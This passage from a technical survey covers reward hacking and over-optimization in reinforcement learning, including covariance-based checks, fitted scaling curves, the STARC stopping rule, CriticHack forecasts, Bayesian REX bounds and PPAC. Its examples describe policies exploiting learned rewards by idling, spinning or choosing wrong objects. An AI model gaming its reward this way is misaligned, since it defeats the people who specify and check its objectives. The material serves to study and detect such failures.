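A short training run can move the policy further because each update builds on the previous one, but the run has to be long enough to change behaviour noticeably. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a method that trains a trial policy for several updates and evaluates the result before accepting new data. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single gradient step did not reliably prevent reward hacking.

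### Why the correlation on the policy's own samples matters

Let G(τ) be the true return of a trajectory τ and Ĝ(τ) its predicted return. Suppose optimization multiplies each trajectory's starting probability p₀(τ) by e^{βĜ(τ)} and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\beta(\tau)=\frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{\beta \hat G(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}p_0(\tau')\,e^{\beta \hat G(\tau')}}$$

Setting β = 0 changes nothing, and a larger β means stronger optimization. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ has the same form, with β = 1/λ.

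When β increases slightly, the probability of a trajectory changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,p_\beta(\tau)}{d\beta}=p_\beta(\tau)\big(\hat G(\tau)-\mathbb{E}_\beta[\hat G]\big)$$

so a trajectory becomes more likely if its predicted return is above the current average. Multiplying by G(τ) and adding up over all trajectories gives the change in expected true return:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[G]=\mathbb{E}_\beta[G\hat G]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[G]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[\hat G]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(G,\hat G)$$

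*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to describe how quickly probability moves into a set of hard cases.

The true return changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the predicted return, which has the same sign as their correlation. Measuring this correlation on the current policy's own trajectories therefore shows whether a little more optimization will raise or lower the true return. Over-optimization starts when the correlation changes from positive to negative. The predicted return can't be used to detect this change, because it rises at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative.

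Near the turning point the correlation is close to zero, so its sign is hard to measure. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 385 independent trajectories. But the true return is also nearly flat there, so stopping a little late reduces it only slightly.

Extrapolation would be easier if the true return could change direction only once. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem to this effect for best-of-n and exponential reweighting, and they say that it holds for any bounded, non-negative true reward. That is too general, as the following true returns show:

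| Rank by predicted return | True return |
|---|---|
| Lowest 90% | 0 |
| Next 9.9% | 1 |
| Next 0.099% | 0 |
| Top 0.001% | 1 |

The expected true return of best-of-n rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 30, falls to 0.06 at n = 5,000, and rises again to almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. The expected true return is guaranteed to change direction only once as n increases if the average true return at each predicted return changes direction only once as the predicted return increases. In such cases, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues propose can find the best n from samples with both predicted and true returns.

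### Where the relation breaks down

The formula reweights whole trajectories, including the part that depends on luck. In the earlier coin example, both rewards give 1,000 or −1,000 depending on the coin, and they differ only in which button earns an extra 1. Training can change only the agent's choice of button. If the agent presses buttons at random, the covariance between the two rewards for a single step is about a million. The coin contributes 1,000,000 and the buttons contribute −0.25.

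Averaging over repeated runs with the same actions removes the effect of luck, but this takes a lot of sampling for long trajectories. A simpler precaution is to compute the covariance separately for each starting state, or for each prompt to a language model, because the policy cannot choose these. This also prevents the distortion that potential shaping causes when the starting states differ.

Rare exploits cause a different problem, because a sample taken under weak optimization can miss them. Suppose the learned reward predicts every ordinary trajectory's return exactly, and these returns follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One trajectory in a million is an exploit with a predicted return of 10 and a true return of −10. At β = 0, the correlation between predicted and true returns is 0.9998. As β increases, the expected true return rises to 0.86 at β = 0.97,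 where the exploit makes up 1% of trajectories. At β = 2, the exploit makes up 98.5% of trajectories and the expected true return is −9.8. Even at β = 0.5, a fresh sample of 1,000 trajectories has only a 12% chance of containing the exploit.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the same explanation for their traffic simulator. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation under normal driving is weak evidence about what happens when cars do.

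Real optimizers do not follow the formula exactly. A neural network cannot adjust the probability of each trajectory separately, so an update that encourages one behaviour also affects similar ones. Training can also lead to behaviour that the starting policy would practically never produce. These are reasons to recompute the covariance from new samples as training proceeds.

### Gao et al.'s curves, and what later work changed

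The first well-known formulas for extrapolating over-optimization came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with GPT-3 language models and used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and then optimized against these. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward fitted these curves:

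$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^{a/b − 1}. For example, suppose best-of-n gains 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2, and that reaching d = 2 takes about 150 samples per prompt. Then a = 1 and b = 0.2, so the gain should peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

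Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula in much this way. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less suitable for short probes, which take their measurements near the start of optimization. The formula's slope is infinite at the start, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably doesn't hold there.

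A best-of-n curve also cannot show the KL divergence at which reinforcement learning will start to fail, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach the same improvement and the same amount of over-optimization. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the predicted reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so a probe on a small model might be informative about a larger one, but this comparison covers only two sizes.

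The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the true score on a single prompt can fall and then recover. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected the answer "a sponge", best-of-100 "a tornado" and best-of-30,000 "a pothole". The true scores of these answers were 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, while the predicted score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues think the true reward eventually falls mainly because of responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Ordinary noise cannot explain the decline. If true rewards are normally distributed and the learned reward adds independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high learned reward favors some noise along with quality, but the true reward still rises.

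*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement-learning formula, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. This formula has half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fits about as well. The reinforcement-learning formula and the quadratic in d can give different forecasts beyond the measured range.

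Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing more to gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

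They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For their smallest learned reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the dependence is still uncertain. They applied only best-of-n and the exponential formula to sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

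The rise and fall still occurs with newer reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as standard best-of-n draws more samples.

### A stopping rule based on reward distance

The methods above need true returns for the behaviour they test. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule that needs no true returns during training but does require an upper limit on the distance between the learned reward and the true one.

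A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its return is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The frequencies possible in a given environment form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and training moves the policy through this shape in the direction that most quickly raises the return predicted by the learned reward. If the angle between the learned and the true reward is below 90°, the true return also rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, where a direction that raises the predicted return may lower the true one.

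The angle is a STARC distance. If it is known to be at most θ, training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|\hat R\|$$

Here Ĵ is the predicted return, η contains the policy's frequencies, and ‖R̂‖ is the size of the learned reward after removing parts that cannot affect the ordering of policies. The left side is the gain in predicted return per unit of change in behaviour, and its maximum is ‖R̂‖. With θ = 30°, training stops when this ratio falls below half of its maximum. If training continued, the return under at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the learned reward would fall. The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.

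Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Given the correct angle, the rule prevented every such drop, but it also stopped many runs that would have continued to improve. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

In practice, the rule's weak point is its estimate of the angle θ. If θ is too small, the policy can do as badly as it would without a stopping rule, and a distance measured only where the demonstrators went can easily be too small. An overestimate is safe but stops optimization earlier than necessary. In the STARC experiment in Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it corresponds to an angle of about 53°, so the rule would stop as soon as the gain fell below 80% of its maximum, even though the reward was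 perfect.

### CriticHack predicts which failures will grow

The covariance relation holds for any quantity one can measure on a trajectory, including one that is 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The covariance of this quantity with the predicted return is the behaviour's frequency multiplied by the difference between the average predicted return of trajectories that show the behaviour and the average of all trajectories. Weak optimization therefore makes a behaviour more common if the trajectories that show it have an above-average predicted return. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this condition for language models that agree with a user's mistaken beliefs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

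*CriticHack* tests the rule on robot policies trained with PPO. In one task, the robot should open the middle drawer but sometimes opens the upper one. In another, it should stack a red cube on a block but sometimes stacks a decoy. The check has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
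3. Score every attempt with the learned reward.
4. Predict an increase in wrong-object failures if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they could replace.

The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. The table shows five of the nine cases. "Modified Robometer" is the repair described earlier, which puts unnamed objects back before scoring.

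| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of comparison group | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, modified Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
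| Stacking, modified Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

The prediction was correct in all nine cases, measured against training on the simulator's own success signal. The researchers predicted an increase in five cases and no increase in four, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is a good record, but the nine cases are not independent tests, because they come from only two tasks and several share a starting policy.

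In the drawer task, training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Wrong-object failures also rose on a physical robot, where policies trained in simulation on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's success signal.

Choosing the comparison group requires some knowledge of the policy. For the drawer, the group is all attempts. For the stacking task, it is the successful stacks, because the policy picks a cube by its position, so each decoy stack takes the place of a target stack. In another arrangement of the cubes, Robometer training eliminated decoy stacks, as predicted. Those stacks probably scored above the average of all attempts, which includes many low-scoring failures, so comparing them with all attempts would have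 led to a false alarm.

*CriticHack* also forecasts the size of the changes, in a simpler setup where the policy chooses from 24 fixed noise sequences. Its 20 training runs gave 26 cases in which the formula produced a forecast, counting a stacking run once for each decoy used in its evaluation. Across these cases, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. However, these forecasts used the increase in predicted reward that each run achieved, which is unknown before training.

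The failures in these experiments were already common, occurring in 14% to 20% of the starting policy's attempts. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking will begin and finds that the starting policy does not provide enough information. A policy that rarely exploits the reward at first may discover the exploit during training and quickly use it more often. The method therefore also learns from earlier training runs and considers the whole training setup. This finding is compatible with the nine correct predictions, which covered only the direction in which a visible behaviour would change, and not timing or exploits that had yet to occur.

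### Forecasting the effect of changing the reward

Developers often revise a reward model after noticing that it favours something superficial, such as long answers. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict the effect of such a revision. Any feature of the responses should change in proportion to its covariance with Δr, the new reward minus the old one, where the covariance is calculated for each prompt and then averaged.

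The experiment used nine copies of a reward model. Eight were trained to give more or less reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and the ninth was left unaltered as a control. A policy was trained on each reward for 200 steps from each of six versions of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which made 54 runs. All the forecasts were fixed beforehand. The average of two stronger reward models served as the true reward.

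Two of the eight alterations made the responses extremely long, with 48% of responses reaching the length limit under one and 30% under the other. The main analysis excludes both under a rule set in advance. The other six gave 24 forecasts, each of a change in one of the four features, and 20 of these had the same direction for all six starting policies. The table shows how well the forecasts did early and late in training.

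| | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct directions, out of 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Share of the change explained, for headers and bold, list markers and length | 81% | 82% |
| Rank correlation between forecast and actual change in the gap between predicted and true reward | 0.94 | −0.77 |

The shares of change explained are somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted a scaling factor for each feature after the runs. They kept these factors fixed in a further test, where they replaced the original reward model with three better ones. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in all seven cases where it was the same across the starting policies, and they explained 66% of the change.

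The last row matters most for detecting over-optimization, since a widening gap between predicted and true reward is a sign of it. The forecast ranked the six alterations almost perfectly at first and in nearly the opposite order later, though it still predicted the features themselves. A short training run would have misled developers too, because the actual ranking at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the ranking at step 200. The order didn't change for the three better reward models.

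Wang and colleagues trace the reversal to changes that lowered the reward for headers. Policies trained on those rewards moved two to three times as far from their starting behaviour as predicted. In a later experiment, they recomputed the covariance after such a reduction at step 400 and found that it had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. They recommend recomputing the covariance during training and tracking how far the policy has moved.

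### How far the results apply to ranked demonstrations

None of these experiments used a reward fitted to ranked demonstrations as T-REX does. Robometer comes closest, since it learns partly from trajectory comparisons. The covariance relation doesn't depend on how a reward was learned, so it also applies to T-REX, although the amount of optimization that follows differs.

The language models and robots could already perform their tasks at least some of the time before training, but T-REX's Atari policies start out nearly random and train for 50 million frames. A policy that always picks the same action has a KL divergence of log 18 ≈ 2.9 per step from one that picks uniformly among 18 actions, or about 2,890 over 1,000 steps. Best-of-n with a million trajectories reaches only 12.8, which is too close to random play to reveal much about what a competent player would do.

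A policy trained to copy the demonstrations, as in D-REX, is a better starting point. Its trajectories mostly stay within the demonstrated range, so the first correlation checks the learned reward within that range. Strong best-of-n selection from such a policy may produce some trajectories slightly better than the demonstrations. To test extrapolation further, evaluators have to train on the learned reward and repeat the measurement at checkpoints, using the reward that the policy actually receives. For T-REX on Atari, that is the reward after the sigmoid.

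Such checks might have caught the failure in Reacher, where the robot learned to spin its arm. Once some trajectories at a checkpoint spin faster than others, the faster ones are likely to have higher predicted returns and lower true ones, which lowers the correlation. If the checkpoints were close enough together, this drop would appear after spinning had begun to spread but before it dominated. If they were too far apart, the policy could go from almost no spinning to constant spinning between two measurements. If every trajectory then spun at about the same speed, differences in how well the arm reached its target could even make the correlation positive again. Evaluators should therefore report the average true return with the correlation at every checkpoint.

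## Judging a reward when the true reward cannot be computed

Nearly every test so far needs true returns. Without them, developers can check whether different rewards that fit the ranking lead to similar evaluations of a policy, or whether policies score higher under the learned reward as they become more like an expert's. They can also ask people to judge a limited number of trajectories.

### Sampling many rewards that fit the same ranking

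T-REX produces a single reward, although many others would fit the ranking almost as well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which samples rewards from a *posterior distribution*, in which a reward is more probable the better it explains the ranking. The probability of the ranking under a given reward is the product, over all ranked pairs, of the fraction in T-REX's loss.

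Older Bayesian methods have to find an optimal policy for every reward they consider, which in Atari takes more than ten hours per reward. Bayesian REX avoids this as follows:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to compress each state s into 64 numbers, its *features* φ(s). The training tasks are to rank pieces of demonstrations as T-REX does, reconstruct the screen, and predict the action between two states, the next state's features and the time between two states.
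2. Freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s), so that only the 64 weights in w remain unknown.
3. Add up the features along each demonstration once. Multiplying this total by w gives the predicted return, so trying new weights takes very little computation.
4. Start from random weights and repeatedly propose a small random change. Accept it if it makes the ranking more probable. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the new probability of the ranking divided by the old one. Over many steps, the weights visited approximate a sample from the posterior.
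5. Run the policy under evaluation 100 times and average its feature totals. Multiplying this average by each sampled w gives one predicted return per sampled reward.

With 66 comparisons, a laptop produces 100,000 sampled rewards in about five minutes.

The mean of a policy's predicted returns is the usual estimate of its value, and their 5th percentile is a pessimistic one. Suppose policy P has a predicted return of 10 under all of 100 sampled rewards, and policy Q has 30 under 90 of them and −100 under the other 10. Q has the higher mean (17 against 10), but its 5th percentile is −100. If the posterior is right, a policy's true return exceeds its 5th percentile with 95% probability, so Brown and colleagues use this percentile as a lower bound.

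### Policies that do nothing

The test of the bound compared partly trained Atari players with an idle policy, which never acts but in some games can collect a survival bonus for a very long time. In the table, players A and D are the weakest and strongest of four checkpoints trained on the game score. The "most probable reward" is the sampled reward with the highest posterior probability. The last column is the mean divided by the average number of steps, multiplied by 1,000.

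| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | Game score | Mean per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Player A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 12.5 |
| | Player D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 19.4 |
| | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | Player A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| | Player D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 13.6 |
| | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 | 11.2 |
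| | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Seaquest | Player A | 24.3 | 10.8 | 338.6 | 22.5 |
| | Player D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 | 24.6 |
| | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 24.7 |

In all three games, the idle policy had a higher mean than the best checkpoint. The lower bound clearly flagged the idle policy in Beam Rider, where it lasted almost 100,000 steps. Over that many steps, even slight uncertainty about the reward for doing nothing adds up to a large difference in return. But in Seaquest, at least 95% of the sampled rewards made idling worthwhile, so the long game raised the lower bound too, to more than 30 times player D's.

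The results in Breakout are mixed. The idle policy, which never releases the ball, had a lower bound slightly above player A's, and the best-performing policy had by far the worst bound. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because no demonstration scored more than 32, so the ranking gave little evidence about hitting the higher layers of bricks. The bound is lower for unfamiliar behaviour, whether good or bad, which is awkward for a method meant to outperform its demonstrations.

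Part of the bound's success also comes from episode length. The mean reward per step, which needs no posterior, already ranks the idle policy last in Beam Rider and Breakout, but it fails in Seaquest, as the bound does.

Adding a few more rankings changed the results considerably. In Breakout, the researchers added one game by the policy trained on the most probable reward, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one idle game, ranked below them. The trained policy's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the idle policy's mean fell from 41.2 to −5.0. In Seaquest, adding a single idle stretch of 3,000 steps lowered the idle policy's mean to −321.7 and its bound to −578.2. The person ranking these games must be able to tell good play from bad, which is easy when one player does nothing.

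Another comparison in Beam Rider removed the effect of length by using the first 2,000 steps of each policy:

| Policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Trained on Bayesian REX's reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Dodging from side to side | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

The lower bound correctly ranked the dodging policy last, but that policy had learned to dodge from an earlier version of the reward, so it wasn't optimized against the posterior used to evaluate it. The bound failed to detect the kind of error that matters most for optimization. It was almost twice as high for the policy trained on the current reward as for the one trained on the game score, even though the first policy scored less than a third as many points.

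Bounds are also hard to interpret on their own. In Enduro, a good game by a human player had a lower bound of −113.2, which was the highest bound among four human games. The lowest belonged to a player who deliberately rammed other cars. The bounds therefore ranked these games sensibly, but a negative value did not by itself indicate a problem.

Brown and colleagues tried two ways of producing many rewards that take less computation. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, gave the idle policy in Seaquest a bound of 10,478.5, compared with 214.2 for player D. Five separately trained T-REX networks gave the idle policy the lowest mean in all five games tested. But in Breakout and Seaquest they also rated all three stronger checkpoints below player A, so their estimates were of little use for choosing among real players.

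### Mistakes that every sampled reward shares

Bayesian REX samples only the weights, so every sampled reward assigns the same value to two states with the same features. The bound can therefore reveal a mistake only if some of the sampled rewards do not share it.

The robot that moved a spoon past a patient's mouth illustrates this. Let x again be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Suppose x is the only relevant feature and its sampled weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2. A spoon 10 cm behind the mouth then has a predicted reward between 8 and 12, while a spoon at the mouth has a predicted reward of 0, so even the most pessimistic sample gives the wrong position a higher reward.

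Now suppose the features include both x and −|x|. The two are identical in front of the mouth, so the ranking cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. If all divisions of a total weight of 1 are equally likely, the predicted reward 10 cm behind the mouth ranges from −10 to 10. Its mean is 0 and its 5th percentile is −9, a clear warning. Only this second set of features leaves room for doubt, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds depend on good features, as well as on accurate preferences and thorough sampling, and leave detecting missing features to future work.

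Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this limit for groups of evaluators, such as reward models. If three evaluators each give a response a score of 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 2 with a shared error of 6. The evaluators agree in both cases, so measuring their disagreement cannot distinguish the two. Doing so requires information from outside the group or an additional assumption about the errors.

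More evaluators help little if their errors are similar. When J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.8, five evaluators are worth 1.19 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.25.

Experiments with language models show that combining evaluators does not remove the errors they share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that using a group of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models differed in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. Some exploits remained because all the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators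 at first became more accurate on school mathematics problems. With longer training, the evaluators' reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

Shared errors can also mislead the clustering by EPIC distance that Gleave and colleagues propose. Suppose five rewards fitted to the same ranked demonstrations lie within 0.1 of one another, and a sixth, fitted to separate human corrections, is 0.6 from all of them. The sixth could still be the right one, because the other five may share a mistake.

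### PPAC compares the reward with a sequence of policies

A different approach is to build policies whose quality ranking is known and check whether the learned reward ranks them the same way. Wang, Ou and colleagues do this with the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They start with pairs of trajectories from the same starting state, one preferred and one rejected. They assume that a single expert policy, optimal under the true reward, produced all the preferred trajectories and that a single worse policy produced all the rejected ones.

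PPAC first trains a policy to copy the rejected trajectories. It also estimates Qᴱ(s, a), the true return from taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. An existing imitation-learning method learns this function from the preferred trajectories alone by rating the expert's actions above the alternatives. PPAC then repeatedly moves the policy towards actions with a high Qᴱ:

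$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^E(s,a)/\alpha}$$

A larger α makes each change smaller. PPAC selects K policies from this sequence at roughly even intervals of estimated value, runs each from the starting states in the data, and ranks them by predicted return. The coefficient is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were built, averaged over starting states. Computing it requires an environment in which to run the policies, but not the true reward or any training on the learned reward.

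Even with an exact Qᴱ, an update can lower the true return, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that every update raises it from every state. Suppose an agent can take a flat road, worth 0, or a ridge, where a correct step is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. The expert takes the ridge and steps correctly, so Qᴱ is higher for the ridge. The current policy takes the ridge half the time but steps correctly only 1% of the time, for a true return of −4.9. With α = 10, one update raises the probability of taking the ridge to 73% but that of a correct step to only 7%, and the true return falls to −6.3. The next update raises it to −2.5. The order of successive policies can therefore be wrong where early mistakes greatly reduce the return, because Qᴱ is the return when the expert takes over after the first action.

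The validation used two tasks, a grid world in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door, and the simulated robot HalfCheetah. The researchers constructed five rewards of decreasing quality for each task and compared PPAC with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), the tau-b measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
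|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid world) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The true reward scored near 1 in these tasks, so the policies were almost in the right order. PPAC also distinguished the two flawed rewards from the true one, while TAC did not, because even a flawed reward can rank every expert trajectory above every much worse one. *STARC* distance, which uses the true reward, rated the shaped reward in HalfCheetah as worse than the one with a small bonus, although shaping is harmless. Estimation error had caused a similar problem for STARC in Reacher.

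The last row shows a weakness in the scoring, even though its scores look reassuring. A constant reward contains no information, so it should score near 0. In the grid world it scores −0.94, probably because better policies finish sooner and so collect less of a positive constant. A constant of −1 per step would then score about +0.94. HalfCheetah episodes normally have a fixed length, but the policies there form a single path from worse to better, so a random reward that happens to drift upwards along that path would also score close to 1.

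The sequence ends at the expert policy, so it doesn't extend above the demonstrated range. When demonstrations are imperfect, the "expert" is only the preferred demonstrator, and PPAC tests whether the reward is right up to that level. The reward that made a robot arm spin in Reacher could pass if none of the policies in the sequence spun. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows adequacy only where the supplied trajectories provide coverage. A low score is more informative, since a reward that ranks familiar policies incorrectly is unlikely to be right beyond them.

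### Showing people the highest-scored trajectories

Evaluators can test the reward above the demonstrated range by picking trajectories that it scores far above the best demonstration and asking people whether those trajectories are better. If a judge is reliable, every "no" reveals an error in the reward. This check can catch mistakes that all the sampled rewards share, because it selects trajectories by predicted return rather than by disagreement among those rewards.

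The trajectories can come from a lightly optimized policy or from a model of the environment, which lets people inspect dangerous behaviour before any robot tries it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses such a model in a method called ReQueST. The method first learns from random behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for imaginary trajectories that have a high or low predicted reward, for which the predictions of several reward networks differ widely, or that barely resemble earlier examples. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the networks train on the labels.

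The search also favours trajectories that are likely under the environment model. Without this restriction, it can produce sequences that make no sense to a person or could never occur, but too strong a restriction rules out the unusual behaviour the search is meant to find. In a navigation task, the learned reward identified every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. However, the users were simulated, so their labels came from a known reward and contained no human mistakes.

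Bayesian REX can help choose which policies people review. A policy with a high mean and a low bound is either an exploit or a real improvement that the ranking doesn't cover. In Breakout, the policy that scored 401 and the idle policy both fit this description, and a person could tell them apart by watching one game of each.

### How many labels it takes

To estimate the learned reward's ranking accuracy within a margin m at 95% confidence, evaluators need at most

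$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.25}{m^2}$$

independent pairs, if the judges make no mistakes. But people do make mistakes, and the majority votes collected for T-REX were right on only 88% of the labelled pairs in Breakout and 59% in Enduro. If judges are right with probability c, and their errors are independent of the reward's, the share of pairs A on which they agree with the reward gives an estimate of its accuracy:

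$$p=\frac{A-(1-c)}{2c-1}$$

Dividing by 2c − 1 magnifies the sampling error, so the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1/(2c − 1)²:

| Margin | Perfect judges | Judges right 88% of the time | Judges right 59% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 167 | 2,965 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 666 | 11,857 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 1,848 | 32,936 |

Many projects can collect a few hundred labels when the difference between trajectories is easy to see. The labels must cover behaviour above the demonstrated range, and the trajectory pairs should come from separate runs, because a hundred clips of the same trick provide little more evidence than one.

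*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) offers a rough practical test of whether a reward's TAC on existing preferences can predict which trained racing agents a vision-language model judge will prefer. TAC's predictions were clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences.

Without the true reward, c is also unknown, but evaluators can estimate it from how often two people agree when they judge the same pairs separately. If both are right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 79% of pairs. Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures of quality with independent errors, because noise in a single measure looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share. Two people watching the same video may share errors too. If the camera faces the patient and the picture has little depth, both may think that a spoon behind the head has reached the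 mouth. In that case, adding a second camera angle would help more than adding a third judge.

Evaluators can add the labelled trajectories to the ranking and refit the reward, as in Breakout and Seaquest. They then need new trajectories and labels to test the refitted reward, because it was fitted to the old ones and a policy trained on it may find a different exploit.

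## One small example measured in every way

All the tests can be applied to one learned reward in an artificial example small enough to calculate by hand. The learned reward is faulty by design. A robot has a single state and acts for ten steps. At each step it makes progress on its task, stays idle or spins. The true reward is 1 for progress and 0 for the other two actions. The learned reward is the same except that it gives 2 for a spin. A trajectory's true return is therefore its number of progress steps, and its predicted return is that number plus 2 for every spin.

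| Trajectories | (Progress steps, spins) | True returns | Predicted returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | (1,0), (2,0), (3,1), (4,1) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Six better ones | (5,1), (6,0), (7,1), (8,0), (9,1), (10,0) | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7, 6, 9, 8, 11, 10 |
| Two with many spins | (2,8), (0,10) | 2, 0 | 18, 20 |

The learned reward ranks the demonstrations perfectly, as does any reward that gives 1 for progress, 0 for idling and more than −1 for a spin. The ranking therefore barely constrains the spin reward, but the result of training depends on it. The best policy always makes progress if the spin reward is below 1 and always spins if it is above 1.

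The training loss pushes in the wrong direction. Only the two better demonstrations contain a spin, so rewarding spins widens the gap between them and the worse two. With the reward for progress fixed at 1, the loss that Brown and colleagues use for T-REX is 0.72 for the faulty reward and 1.24 for the true one. (T-REX scores states, but the same formula works for actions.)

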